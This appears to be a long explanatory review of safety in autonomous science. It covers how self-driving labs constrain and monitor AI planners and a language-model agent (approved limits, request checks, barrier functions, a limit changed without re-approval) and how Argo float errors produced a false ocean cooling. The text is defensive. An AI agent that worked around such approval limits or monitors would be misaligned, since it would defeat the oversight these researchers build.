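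Halting can itself be dangerous. Wattoo and colleagues point out that a person could bump into an arm that has stopped while holding a volatile substance. Switching off the stirrer or cooling pump halfway through a reaction that gives off heat could cause the runaway that the halt was meant to prevent. The software therefore needs a safe state to move to at each stage, and for some stages that means continuing to cool and stir.

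### Robot arms that cannot tell when a step has failed

RABIT depends on devices that can report their own state. A plastic rack can't report that it is sitting crooked.

Many laboratory arms don't check whether objects are where the program expects them to be. They work without this check as long as nothing is out of place, because they return to stored positions very precisely. The arm that the University of Liverpool uses is accurate to 0.15 millimetres. Force sensors can detect an unexpected obstacle, but they can't detect that a vial has slipped out of the gripper. The laboratory as a whole can still run in a closed loop even though the arm's movements lack feedback.

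Cameras could supply the feedback, but most existing detectors recognise only one kind of object, and each needs its own training images. *Closed-Loop* (2025) describes a similar gap in monitoring the chemistry. Self-driving laboratories generally don't check whether a solid has melted or dissolved, although chemists use these changes to decide when to stop heating or adding solvent.

*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision system for Liverpool's mobile robots. The arm first photographs a printed marker on the instrument to locate it precisely. After putting down a rack, it takes another picture and sends it to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model's output indicates whether the rack is in place, which way it is off and whether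 the robot can fix it. If the rack has shifted sideways, the arm nudges it and the system checks again, but if the rack has rotated, the robot pauses and requests human help.

The team trained the model on images of correctly placed racks and deliberately moved ones, which raised its accuracy on the test images from 42.9% to 97.9%. In a further 200 tests with racks and plates moved by hand, LIRA made five errors, three of them with a rack in front of a cluttered background.

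If an arm misplaced one item in 100, about 10% of runs of the main Liverpool workflow, which has 11 placements, would contain a misplaced item. If LIRA caught 97.5% of these errors, as the 200 tests suggest, about 0.3% of runs would contain an undetected one.

That estimate assumes that real errors resemble the staged ones, which the study could not establish. When the robot ran the workflow itself, it misplaced nothing, so LIRA never had to correct an unstaged error. A rack resting on a fallen vial might look different from one that someone nudged to the left. In a separate trial, the robot completed 600 pick-ups and insertions over eight hours without a failure. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

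Even with the checks, a run took 873 seconds of arm time instead of 1,367. Most of the saving came from finding a marker by camera, which takes 5 seconds, instead of touching a reference cube, which took 53.

Training on the particular laboratory seems to matter a great deal. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a test of whether models can spot robot failures in chemistry laboratories, four general-purpose vision-language models were 47% to 60% accurate. They scored only 6% to 14% on identifying when the failure happened. These results, and the poor scores for recognising hazards in the LABSHIELD test, are a reason not to rely on an off-the-shelf model as the only safety monitor.

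### Operating limits and staged execution in Safe-SDL

A camera can detect a misplaced rack only after the robot has put it down. Zhang and colleagues want software to check an action before the robot performs it, because a valid command can still be dangerous. A hotplate will accept the command "Heat to 80 °C" whether the flask on it contains water or ether, which boils at about 35 °C.

Their first barrier is a set of operating limits that a computer can check. The state of the laboratory, x, is a list of temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of chemicals and so on. Each limit is a function that must not rise above zero:

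cᵢ(x) ≤ 0

A maximum temperature of 80 °C can be written as the function T − 80, where T is the temperature in °C and the result must not exceed zero. Other functions can describe places a robot arm must not enter, chemicals that must not come into contact, or steps that must happen in order. The laboratory is within its limits only if all these conditions hold.

The second barrier is a fixed sequence for carrying out each action. The planner submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment and records its current state. The software then tests the action on a digital twin, a software model of the machine and its surroundings. If the simulation stays within the limits throughout, the real machine performs the action while sensors monitor it for departures from the prediction. The software confirms that the result matches the request before releasing the equipment. A failure at any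 stage aborts the action.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI planner that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. Slow addition spreads out the release of heat so the cooling can keep up. It would be less safe if the reaction were slow to start, because unreacted material could build up and then react all at once.

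### Slowing a vessel down before it overheats

A simulation can be wrong, so the third barrier, a control barrier function, operates during the experiment. It restricts how fast the laboratory may approach a limit.

Let h be the distance from the limit. For a limit of 80 °C,

h = 80 − T

A simple form of the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ sets how quickly the vessel may use up its remaining margin. Take γ = 0.1 per minute. Since h falls by one degree whenever T rises by one, the condition becomes

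dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (80 − T)

A vessel at 70 °C may therefore warm by at most 1 °C a minute.

| Temperature | Distance from the limit | Fastest permitted warming |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 20 °C | 2 °C a minute |
| 70 °C | 10 °C | 1 °C a minute |
| 75 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 °C a minute |
| 79 °C | 1 °C | 0.1 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | none |

At 70 °C, the controller reduces a planner command of 3 °C a minute to 1 °C a minute, but leaves a command of 0.5 °C a minute unchanged. In general, it picks the permitted command closest to the planner's. A vessel that starts at 70 °C and always warms at the maximum permitted rate would reach 76.3 °C after ten minutes and 78.6 °C after 20, but would never reach 80 °C.

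This mathematical guarantee holds only under several assumptions, one of which is that the sensor is accurate. If a thermometer reads 5 °C low, the controller will keep the thermometer's reading below 80 °C while the contents approach 85 °C. Even an accurate thermometer can miss a hot spot elsewhere in the vessel.

The guarantee also assumes continuous measurement and control, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If the controller checks only every 15 minutes and allows a vessel at 70 °C to warm by 1 °C a minute, the vessel could reach 85 °C by the next check.

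A reaction can also produce heat faster than the controller can remove it. Suppose the vessel is at 70 °C with the heater off, the reaction alone would warm it by 4 °C a minute, and full cooling can offset only 2.5 °C of this. The vessel will warm by at least 1.5 °C a minute whatever the controller does, which is more than the rule allows. A barrier function is valid only if some available command always satisfies the rule, so h = 80 − T is not valid for this reactor. A valid function would also have to account for how much unreacted material is in the vessel and how much heat it could release. A laboratory looking for new reactions may not have this information. Zhang and colleagues recommend conservative limits for unfamiliar reactions until someone has measured how they behave.

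The paper does not test the complete system. Its evidence that the system is needed comes from other researchers' benchmarks, in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Those benchmarks don't show that these barriers would prevent accidents. The paper's catalyst example omits measured temperatures and the name of the reaction. It proposes useful measures, such as how often the software blocks a safe action and how long it takes to respond to a hazard, but leaves results from real laboratories to a later version.

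Some of the barriers it recommends are much older and simpler, such as the rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure and vents a vessel before the vessel can explode. The disc needs no sensor, software or model of the reaction, so it still works if the controller has failed. Using small quantities of reactive material is simpler still, and it limits how much heat any mistake can release.

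### An agent that works within approved limits

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested a language-model agent on a real instrument at the University of Toronto. The agent chose which samples to measure but could not send commands to the instrument. It sent requests to separate laboratory services, which decided whether to carry them out.

Before an experiment, the agent drafts a set of campaign limits that state the goal, the samples it may use, the measurement method, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. A researcher reviews and approves the limits, and enables the agent with a separate switch. The agent can then work without asking permission each time. Software checks every request against the approved limits. A second program on the instrument's own computer checks that the method is on an approved list and that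 the instrument is free.

The instrument was a liquid chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, connected to a mass spectrometer. The team wanted to find which of six oxidising agents, and what amount, would best turn p-toluidine into an orange dye. People prepared 28 wells by hand, 24 with reactions and four as controls. The agent decided the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and reran any measurements that looked faulty. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

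The agent found that potassium permanganate worked best by a wide margin. Three organic chemists reviewed its identification of the dye and agreed. The team also made a reference sample of the dye by a known method, and this gave the same signals in the instrument. The agent correctly flagged two wells as probable failed transfers.

Over the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

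| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

In the first refusal, the services blocked a request that nobody had authorized. The other 11 refusals kept the work orderly. None of the 12 requests seems to have been physically dangerous, so the campaign is good evidence that the checks can handle an agent's routine mistakes, but little evidence of how they would handle a hazardous request. Liu and colleagues describe the checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that they don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

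The campaign also revealed a way to bypass the limits. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, skipping the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change had no effect, but a limit that someone can edit without a new approval protects less than it appears to.

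The system has an emergency stop that blocks new requests until a person releases it. The stop lets an injection already under way finish, which is reasonable for this instrument but would not be for an overheating reactor. The team did not test the stop during the campaign.

The researcher had asked for every well to be measured, so the physical campaign couldn't test how good the agent was at choosing measurements. The team tested this separately in 23 simulated campaigns, in which the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, selected from the stored results. The agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, usually at about the seventh injection. Random selection would take 14.5 injections on average, but that is an easy standard to beat, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation.

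### What instrument standards can express

The Toronto team wrote its checks for one instrument. With shared standards, manufacturers could supply some of the limits in a form that any laboratory's software can read.

SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS are two existing standards for connecting laboratory equipment. In SiLA 2, a manufacturer describes an instrument's commands in a machine-readable file and can give each parameter a unit, a minimum and a maximum. OPC UA LADS is the laboratory version of a communication standard used in factories. It has common descriptions for functions such as temperature control, and a device can publish a value's normal range along with the value.

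Ranges like these can express "no hotter than 80 °C". They are less suited to "no hotter than 35 °C while the flask contains ether", because the hotplate has no information about what is in the flask. Wattoo and colleagues found the same weakness in the limits built into individual devices. Rules that depend on several machines or on the chemicals inside them have to be implemented in software that tracks the whole laboratory.

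Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a research preview of a third standard, the Model Hardware Standard, in August 2026. It is a specification for AI agents to operate physical devices safely, and it began as a collaboration with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia research campus. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a heavy robot arm, whose manufacturer can set the speeds and angles that an AI may use.

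According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the safety limits are in a reference file that software generates from descriptions in ordinary language. The file acts as an interlock only if the driver or device rejects commands that exceed the limits. If the system relies on the agent to read the file and obey it, the limits are only instructions, and the microscope tests in the previous section showed that agents don't always follow instructions. Someone also has to check the conversion from ordinary language, because a mistake there would make the limits wrong.

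noze reports that in the four published pilots, the agent wrote a script that then ran without the agent. Using a fixed script helps safety because people can read it and test it in simulation, and it issues the same commands whenever the inputs are the same. But it can respond only to problems its author anticipated. The MHS standard is still at an early stage, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic will develop safety features with a few partners before releasing the standard more widely.

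### Full autonomy or lasting supervision

Supporters of full autonomy want laboratories that never wait for a person. Forlini (2026), introducing Anthropic's standard in Fortune, imagines microscopes that search for a molecule at all hours with "no humans necessary". The Toronto experiment gives this some support, because the agent kept an expensive instrument in use for a full working day without help.

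Autonomy can also make experiments safer, because an explosion in an empty room injures no one. People are poor at watching screens where almost nothing happens, and they may approve plans they haven't understood. Some processes are also too fast for people to intervene. Zhang and colleagues cite a method of making materials that heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so only automatic protection could respond in time.

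Yet the same paper assumes that AI planners will always make errors and that laboratories should be designed to handle them, and it describes full autonomy as out of reach for now. It proposes that a laboratory reduce supervision step by step, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident, and restore it automatically after any incident. That threshold is reasonable for dropped vials but much too low for fires. After 300 operations without a fire, the true rate could still be as high as one fire per 100 operations.

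The strongest reason to keep people involved is that barriers cover only the hazards someone thought of. A chemist who smells solvent or sees an unexpected colour can act without a rule for it. LIRA also needs a person whenever a rack has rotated. Any other system that responds safely to trouble by stopping and waiting needs someone to step in too.

These arguments apply to different experiments. Measurements of tiny samples that people have already prepared can reasonably run overnight, because almost any failure can wait until morning. But a student who gets an overnight alert, as at the A-Lab, can't arrive in time to stop a reaction that could run away within minutes. Such a reaction should run unattended only if the small quantities or the physical protection would contain the worst plausible outcome without human help. Otherwise, someone should be in the building. For new chemistry,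 a person should also review the hazards before the run.

### Workplace and machinery rules

Existing safety law covers much of this, whether a person or an AI system plans the experiment. The laboratory standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep a written plan for protecting workers from hazardous chemicals. The plan must identify which procedures need advance approval. Toronto's campaign approval could serve a similar purpose if it included an assessment of chemical hazards. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machinery apply, as does the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards.

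In the European Union, the Machinery Directive applies to robots sold for general use, and a new Machinery Regulation is due to replace it in January 2027. The regulation requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Both laws exempt machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. They may therefore not cover a robot that a university assembles for one project, although the university's duties to its staff still apply.

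Zhang and colleagues propose turning such rules into operating limits that software enforces. This would work well for a fire code's limit on the quantity of solvent, which the software can check against the stock list, but less well for a duty to train staff or to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

Most workplace rules protect people, so they matter most when someone enters the laboratory. A robot that has stopped because of a jam may start moving again as soon as a technician clears it. OSHA's rules on servicing machines generally require workers to disconnect the power and lock it off before they reach into equipment that could restart unexpectedly. Where software can resume a run from another building, pausing the run on screen does not replace this lock.

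## Ocean floats that reported a cooling that had not happened

Argo is an international programme that since 1999 has released thousands of floats, robots that drift through the open ocean measuring its temperature and salinity. Unlike laboratory staff, the scientists who run Argo can rarely take a doubtful instrument out of service and recalibrate it. In 2006, three oceanographers using data from Argo and other sources reported that the upper ocean had lost a great deal of heat in two years. Most of that loss was false, because some floats had matched good temperature readings with the wrong depths and an older type of probe also had a depth error.

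A float follows a fixed programme, unlike the underwater robots that choose where to measure. The hard part is checking its readings from a distance, often a year or more after it takes them.

### How a float works

A float rises or sinks by slightly changing its volume. *Pressure Sensor Drifts in Argo and Their Impacts* (Barker, Dunn and colleagues, 2011) describes how it drifts at a depth of about 1,000 metres and, every ten days, sinks to 2,000 metres and then records pressure, temperature and salinity on the way up to the surface. There it transmits this set of readings, called a profile, by satellite before sinking again. Oceanographers measure pressure in decibars, and the pressure gives the depth because one decibar corresponds to about one metre of water.

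Floats in that period lasted three to five years. Many had their sensors checked before release, but Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023) explain in *Argo salinity* that ships recover floats only when an opportunity arises. Sending a ship to fetch a float would usually cost more than the float is worth. Most are therefore never recalibrated, even though contamination or physical changes can make their sensors less accurate.

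### The cooling reported in 2006

*Recent cooling of the upper ocean* (Lyman, Willis and Johnson, 2006) estimated the heat in the top 750 metres of the ocean from floats, moored buoys, ship instruments and expendable bathythermographs (XBTs), which are disposable probes that measure temperature as they sink. This layer appeared to have gained 8.1 (±1.4) × 10²² joules from 1993 to 2003, then lost 3.2 (±1.1) × 10²² joules by 2005. The loss was about a fifth of what the upper ocean had gained since 1955. Spread evenly through the layer, it amounts to a cooling of about 0.03 °C, so a small error shared by many instruments could produce it.

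Lyman and colleagues checked whether the rapid growth in the number of floats since 2002 had caused the apparent cooling. When they excluded the float data, the cooling remained but was weaker and much less certain. When they used only float data, the cooling was similar in size to their original estimate. They concluded that the cooling was real.

They also estimated the sampling error, which comes from measuring the ocean in only some places. Satellites map the height of nearly the whole sea surface, which rises and falls partly because water expands as it warms. The team took 13 years of these maps and kept only the heights at places where instruments had measured temperature in a particular year. They filled the gaps with a mapping method and compared the resulting global averages with those from the complete maps:

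sampling error = 5.1 × 10²² × √[ Σ(H_full − H_part)² / 13 ]

H_full and H_part are the two global averages for each of the 13 years, in centimetres. The number in front converts a centimetre of sea level into joules of heat. By 2005, the estimated error in a year's heat content had fallen to 0.6 × 10²² joules, far less than the apparent loss.

This was a reasonable way to estimate sampling error, but it could not reveal a systematic error in the instruments. It used only the positions and dates of the temperature measurements and took all the heights from satellites. If every float had read one degree too cold, the estimate would still have been 0.6 × 10²² joules.

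### The cold Atlantic

Other measurements soon conflicted with the reported cooling. According to NASA's *Correcting Ocean Cooling*, Takmeng Wong's group at NASA's Langley Research Center used satellites to compare the energy reaching Earth with the energy leaving it, and found that the planet was still gaining energy after 2003. Most of that energy should have ended up in the ocean. Sea level was also still rising, although water contracts as it cools.

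Meltwater from glaciers and ice sheets could have explained why the sea was rising even while the ocean cooled, as Lyman and colleagues had suggested in their paper. But results published later in 2006 from GRACE, a satellite mission that detects shifts in mass through changes in gravity, indicated that ice was melting too slowly to offset such a large cooling.

Josh Willis, one of the three oceanographers, kept looking for problems in the data. In February 2007, while preparing a talk on ocean cooling, he mapped the latest measurements. Almost the whole Atlantic seemed to have cooled, by more than 1.5 °C in places, and he told his wife he thought the ocean cooling wasn't real.

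The satellite records had shown that something was wrong, but not which instruments were at fault. Willis compared sea level with each kind of ocean measurement to see which ones failed to match. Some new floats were reporting temperatures that were too low, and most of the cooling disappeared when he removed their data. He traced the rest to the XBTs, which Viktor Gouretski and Peter Koltermann had recently found to read warmer than more accurate ship measurements.

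The team published its correction in August 2007, 11 months after the original paper. The A-Lab's correction took more than twice as long. In *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"*, Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2007) attributed most of the cooling to the two instrument biases, in equal parts. They wrote that the original study had not investigated biases between instrument types, so they evidently did not consider its recalculations with and without floats an adequate test.

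*In Situ Data Biases and Recent Ocean Heat Content Variability*, a manuscript that Willis, Lyman and colleagues revised in February 2008, gives one reason those recalculations had missed the problem. Before plotting the estimates in 2006, the team had subtracted from each its long-term average, which hid the fact that XBTs made the ocean look much warmer than floats did.

The 2008 manuscript also extended the analysis by a year and repeated it with different sets of instruments.

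| Data used | Change in upper-ocean heat, 2003–2006 |
|---|---|
| Everything | −7.7 × 10²² joules |
| Everything except the faulty floats | −4.1 × 10²² joules |
| Only the floats without the fault | −0.4 (±1.8) × 10²² joules |

Removing the faulty floats accounts for 3.6 × 10²² joules of the difference, and removing the XBTs and other instruments accounts for another 3.7 × 10²² joules, which is consistent with the equal shares given in the correction. The last row shows no significant warming or cooling. At the 1993–2003 rate, the ocean would have gained about 2.4 × 10²² joules in those three years, so the corrected data also did not show that warming had continued at that rate.

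The XBT problem also affected much older results. Lyman and colleagues had used the same sampling test to judge a cooling in the early 1980s significant. NASA reports that this cooling and other large swings in the record mostly disappeared after researchers corrected the XBT data in 2008. Sydney Levitus, who had led the reconstruction of that record, cautioned that some of the variation remained and might be real.

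### How a wrong depth becomes a wrong temperature

The faulty floats came from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts. The problem was in how the floats processed their data, which paired temperatures and salinities with the wrong pressures. The errors were 2 to 5 decibars near the surface and 10 to 50 decibars below about 400 metres. Their effect on temperature is approximately:

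temperature error = temperature gradient × (true depth − reported depth)

Suppose the water gets 0.02 °C colder with every metre of depth, and a float at 525 metres measures the temperature correctly but reports a depth of 500 metres. The water at 500 metres then appears 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 °C too cold. Willis and colleagues found an average cold bias slightly larger than this between 400 and 700 metres.

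XBTs had the opposite problem. They have no pressure sensor, so scientists calculate depth from how long the probe has been falling. Willis and colleagues compared about 24,000 pairs of nearby XBT and float profiles, leaving out the faulty type of float, and found that XBT depths were about 2% too great. A probe at 490 metres would therefore be recorded at 500 metres and, with the same gradient, the temperature recorded for that depth would be 0.2 °C too high.

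The depth difference grew steadily as the probes fell, which suggests that the assumed falling speed, not the thermometer, was wrong. The team also compared floats with precise instruments lowered from ships. The roughly 2,300 pairs showed no similar pattern, which is good evidence that the XBTs were at fault in the first comparison.

A constant warm bias in the XBTs could look like cooling only because floats were replacing XBTs as the main source of data. The XBTs and other non-float instruments alone gave a heat content 7.5 × 10²² joules higher than the good floats did. If they had 75% of the weight in the combined estimate in the first year and 25% in the last, the estimate would fall by half of that difference, or about 3.8 × 10²² joules, without any change in the ocean. These weights are only an example, but the result is close to the false cooling that remained after the team removed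 the faulty floats.

### How many floats were wrong

WHOI had fitted its floats with sensors from two companies, Falmouth Scientific and Sea-Bird. The published counts differ in which floats they include and in their end dates.

| Source | Floats counted | Number of floats | Profiles | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Falmouth sensors | 287 | about 20,000 | June 2007 |
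| Willis and colleagues | Sea-Bird sensors, affected floats only | about 188 | about 7,000 | June 2007 |
| Barker and colleagues | Falmouth sensors | 279 | 30,961 | January 2009 |

The first two rows add up to about 475 floats and 27,000 profiles. Willis and colleagues give the total as 30,000, or about 8% of all Argo profiles at the time. The figure from Barker and colleagues looks the same, but it covers only the Falmouth floats and runs 18 months longer. At one profile every ten days, those floats could easily have produced the extra 11,000 profiles in that time. Their profiles made up 6.2% of the total by then because Argo had grown. Neither source explains the small difference between 287 and 279 floats.

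The global percentage understates the problem in the Atlantic, where most of the faulty floats were. Willis and colleagues counted about 24,200 faulty profiles taken there between 50° north and 50° south from 2003 to mid-2007, and 31,200 from other institutions' floats, so roughly four in ten of the region's float profiles were wrong. Comparing floats with their neighbours would have revealed a disagreement, but researchers needed historical ship data to tell which group was right.

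By early 2008, exact corrections existed for about half of the faulty profiles. Barker and colleagues still rejected all the Falmouth floats, even those that Argo listed as correctable, because the floats' readings failed the team's own checks.

### A gauge that should read zero

Floats have one measurement with a known correct value, the pressure at the surface, which should be close to zero after subtracting atmospheric pressure. Any difference from zero shows how far the gauge has drifted, and subtracting that difference corrects the whole profile if the error is the same at every depth.

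Two of the three main types of float made this correction automatically. The most common type, APEX, transmitted the surface reading so that people could make the correction later. But older APEX control boards replaced negative readings with zero. A gauge that read 3 decibars too low would therefore seem to have no error, and the float would report its temperatures at depths that were slightly too shallow.

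In data downloaded in January 2009, Barker and colleagues could correct only 57% of APEX profiles. About half of the others came from floats whose boards may have hidden a negative pressure drift. The rest lacked information that scientists might still recover. The team compared floats that had hidden negative drift with nearby floats with good data and found a typical pressure error of about 3 decibars.

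A pressure error of 5 decibars in every float would change the measured temperature of the tropical and subtropical ocean by more than those waters had warmed in 50 years. In practice, positive and negative errors largely cancelled out in the global average of sea level, but not in every region. A different mix of floats might have distorted the global average too.

### Two stages of checking

Argo checks its data in two stages. In the first, called real-time quality control, computers test each profile for obvious faults, such as an impossible date or a temperature outside the range of seawater. Data centres then release the profile, usually within 24 hours of the measurement, because weather and ocean forecasters need it quickly. All the faulty WHOI profiles that Willis and colleagues identified had passed through this stage but had not yet received a scientific review. In a single profile,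 a half-degree error at 500 metres can look like normal variation.

In the second stage, called delayed-mode quality control, an expert examines many months of the float's record. This usually happens 12 to 18 months after the measurement, because a slow drift becomes clear only over time. For salinity, software uses nearby ship measurements and float profiles that have already passed review to estimate what the float should have read. It compares the estimate with the float's reading mainly in deep water, where salinity at a given temperature changes little. The expert then decides whether any difference comes from the sensor or the ocean.

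Suppose ship measurements put the salinity of a deep layer at 34.900, on a scale that roughly corresponds to grams of salt per kilogram of water. A float in that layer reads 34.900 in its first year, 34.915 in its second and 34.930 in its third. If nearby floats and recent ship measurements still show 34.900, an expert can subtract 0.015 from the second year's readings and 0.030 from the third's. But if the water has become saltier, this adjustment will erase a real change. Software can calculate the correction, but deciding whether the sensor has drifted or the water has changed takes knowledge of the region.

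Argo files keep the original and adjusted values side by side, so others can check the adjustment. Each value also has a quality flag. A flag of 1 means good, 3 means bad but potentially correctable, and 4 means bad.

People can oversee the floats even though nobody can repair them. They can correct or reject the readings and stop releasing floats with the same fault. Barker and colleagues report that a defect in one company's pressure sensors halted Argo deployments for nearly a year around 2003.

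### Salinity readings that drifted upwards

A float calculates salinity from how well the water conducts electricity. Argo (2021) warned users that an increased number of conductivity sensors made by Sea-Bird had been drifting towards higher salinity since 2015. In some batches, more than half had drifted by the end of their second year at sea. According to Wong and colleagues, one known cause is that the material encapsulating the sensor deteriorated too early.

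Sea-Bird changed its manufacturing process in 2018 and recalled a more recent batch in 2021. Argo reported that fewer new sensors were drifting in their first year, but many affected floats were already at sea. A fault like this is hard to catch quickly because a sensor can pass its checks before release and work well for months. Meanwhile, the manufacturer may ship more sensors with the same weakness.

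By April 2022, the expert reviews had produced these results for the whole history of Argo.

| Salinity profiles | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|
| Good, with no adjustment needed | about 54% |
| Drifted salty, but correctable | about 10% |
| Drifted fresh, but correctable | about 4% |
| Bad and not correctable | about 12% |
| Waiting for review | about 20% |

About a third of the profiles that experts had reviewed therefore needed correction or were unusable. The fresh drift was mostly an older problem. Contamination caused it while floats sat at the surface transmitting data. Early floats spent 6 to 18 hours there each cycle. A faster satellite link cut this to about 30 minutes, and fresh drift became less common.

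### Flagged data that still reached ocean maps

Many researchers use gridded products, which combine individual float profiles into regular maps of the ocean. Zhou (2024), an editor of the Journal of Geophysical Research: Oceans, summarises a paper in that journal by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) on how the salinity drift affected these products. Most of the products they examined showed an unrealistic rise in the ocean's average salinity. Saltier water is denser and takes up less space, so the false rise was equivalent to sea level falling by about 1 millimetre a year. Disagreement among the products also tripled in 2015–2019.

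An error of a millimetre a year is large when sea level is rising by about 3 millimetres a year, yet a tiny error in salinity can produce it. Density increases by roughly 0.08% for each unit of salinity, so a rise of less than 0.001 would shrink a layer 2,000 metres deep by a millimetre. Argo's expected accuracy for a single salinity reading is only 0.01. Averaging over thousands of floats removes random errors of that size, but it doesn't remove a drift that the floats share.

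There were independent reasons to doubt the rise. Xinfeng Liang, who led the study at the University of Delaware, points out in Thomas (2025), *Data Quality Matters*, that melting ice adds fresh water to the ocean, which should make it less salty. Wong and colleagues also cite studies showing that the mismatch between float data and satellite measurements of sea level and ocean mass grew substantially after 2015.

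The affected data carried quality flags, but flagged readings stay in the file. A group that builds its maps from the original values can therefore include readings that Argo has already marked as bad. Argo may also flag a profile a year after a group downloads it, once an expert has found the drift. A group that never downloads the file again will keep using the unflagged version.

Argo also publishes a "grey list" of active floats that may be malfunctioning. Wong and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because some faults take time to notice and floats leave the list when they stop working. They recommend using adjusted values with a flag of 1 from profiles that experts have reviewed. They also advise users of gridded products to check how much unreviewed data went into them and how often the makers update them.

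Careful data selection can avoid the false rise. Wong and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of five products in which only the one from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography did so, and they attribute this to stricter quality control. *Incorporating Correlated Nugget Effects in Multivariate Spatial Models* (2025), a statistical study of the ocean, likewise used only reviewed profiles, adjusted values and quality flags of 1, and excluded floats with large pressure errors.

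Such strict rules discard most of the newest data. When Barker and colleagues downloaded Argo's files in January 2009, experts had reviewed only 20% of the 2008 data. A forecaster may reasonably accept the other 80%, because a small salinity error matters less to tomorrow's forecast than a missing profile does. Someone calculating a global trend should wait for the review or test whether the result changes without the unreviewed data. The makers of a gridded product could publish a second version that contains only reviewed profiles, so that users can make this comparison.

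### The limits of expert review

Expert review takes a lot of work, and each group that provides data has to review its own floats. Argo gives these groups shared software and manuals to keep their decisions consistent. Reviewing a single float can involve many sources. *Note of Delayed Mode Quality Control of Argo float WMO 6901827* (2026), from the Italian oceanographic institute OGS, lists two collections of ship measurements, a database of reviewed floats, and older ship profiles obtained through personal contacts.

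Good reference data are often missing. Wong and colleagues compared reviewed salinity data with ship profiles taken within 3 degrees and 15 years of each float measurement. Even with these generous limits, only about 20% of the reviewed profiles had a match. The average difference was close to zero, but only 64% of the comparisons agreed to within 0.01. Small calibration errors are especially hard to find because they can be present from the first profile, in which case the expert sees no change over time. The team also found some badly contaminated profiles that reviewers had failed to flag or adjust properly, though these made up less than 1% of the reviewed data.

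Other floats are a useful but less independent reference. If neighbouring floats have sensors from the same bad batch, their readings may drift together. Argo reduces this risk by using as references only floats that have passed review without adjustment. Ship measurements are stronger evidence because scientists can calibrate the instruments and check them against water samples.

Sensors from another manufacturer would also make shared faults less likely. *Accuracy and Long-Term Stability Assessment of Inductive Conductivity Cell Measurements on Argo* tested four floats with a different kind of conductivity sensor, made by RBR, and found no drift in any, although one had a constant error larger than Argo's target. Four floats are too few to establish reliability.

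### Machine-learning checks

Argo now has more than 4,000 floats, and several groups are trying to automate more of the checking. Most existing tests look for only one kind of fault, and Euro-Argo's *Machine Learning applied to Argo floats temperature and salinity Delayed Mode Quality* explains that their alerts accumulate for analysts to study. The developers wanted a single method that could detect any kind of problem.

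*HAD-QC* describes a system that combines Argo's existing rules with an autoencoder and a classifier trained on labelled examples. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress profiles and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a poor reconstruction suggests that a profile is unusual. In *SalaciaML-2-Arctic*, Mieruch, Kreps and colleagues (2025) added a neural network to conventional checks of Arctic temperature and salinity profiles.

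*A machine learning approach for detecting biofouling in oceanographic data* (2026) applies an autoencoder to a different kind of drift. Some floats carry optical sensors that measure chlorophyll and particles in the water, and organisms growing on these sensors can gradually distort the readings. The autoencoder was trained on profiles from 86 floats in the Mediterranean.

These methods could help experts decide which floats to examine first. But an unusual profile may be correct, since real ocean conditions are sometimes unusual, and a profile with a small salinity drift may look normal. A network can also learn to treat a fault as normal if many floats in its training data share it. If someone had trained a network on Atlantic float profiles from 2003 to 2007 without first removing the bad ones, about four in ten of its examples would have had the wrong depths.

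The need for such checks also depends on the sensor. *Statistical Oceanography of Profiling Floats and Surface Drifters* (2026) describes instrument noise as negligible for most uses of Argo temperature data but potentially large for salinity and biological or chemical measurements. Experts could reasonably spend more of their time on those sensors, as long as someone still compares the temperatures with ship and satellite data, because the faulty floats of 2006 reported a false cooling even though their thermometers were accurate.

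## Underwater vehicles lost beneath Antarctic ice

Scientists send AUVs under ice shelves, the floating edges of an ice sheet, to find out how fast the sea is melting the ice from below. Unlike an Argo float, which sends readings by satellite every ten days that scientists can check while it is still at sea, an AUV under the ice sends almost nothing until it comes back out. Britain's Autosub2 was lost this way in 2005 and Sweden's Ran in 2024. Nobody has recovered either vehicle, so the causes remain uncertain.

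The loss of Autosub2 led its operators to develop a way to estimate the chance of losing the next vehicle. The vehicle's owner could then decide before a mission whether that chance was acceptable.

### Why nobody can help a vehicle under an ice shelf

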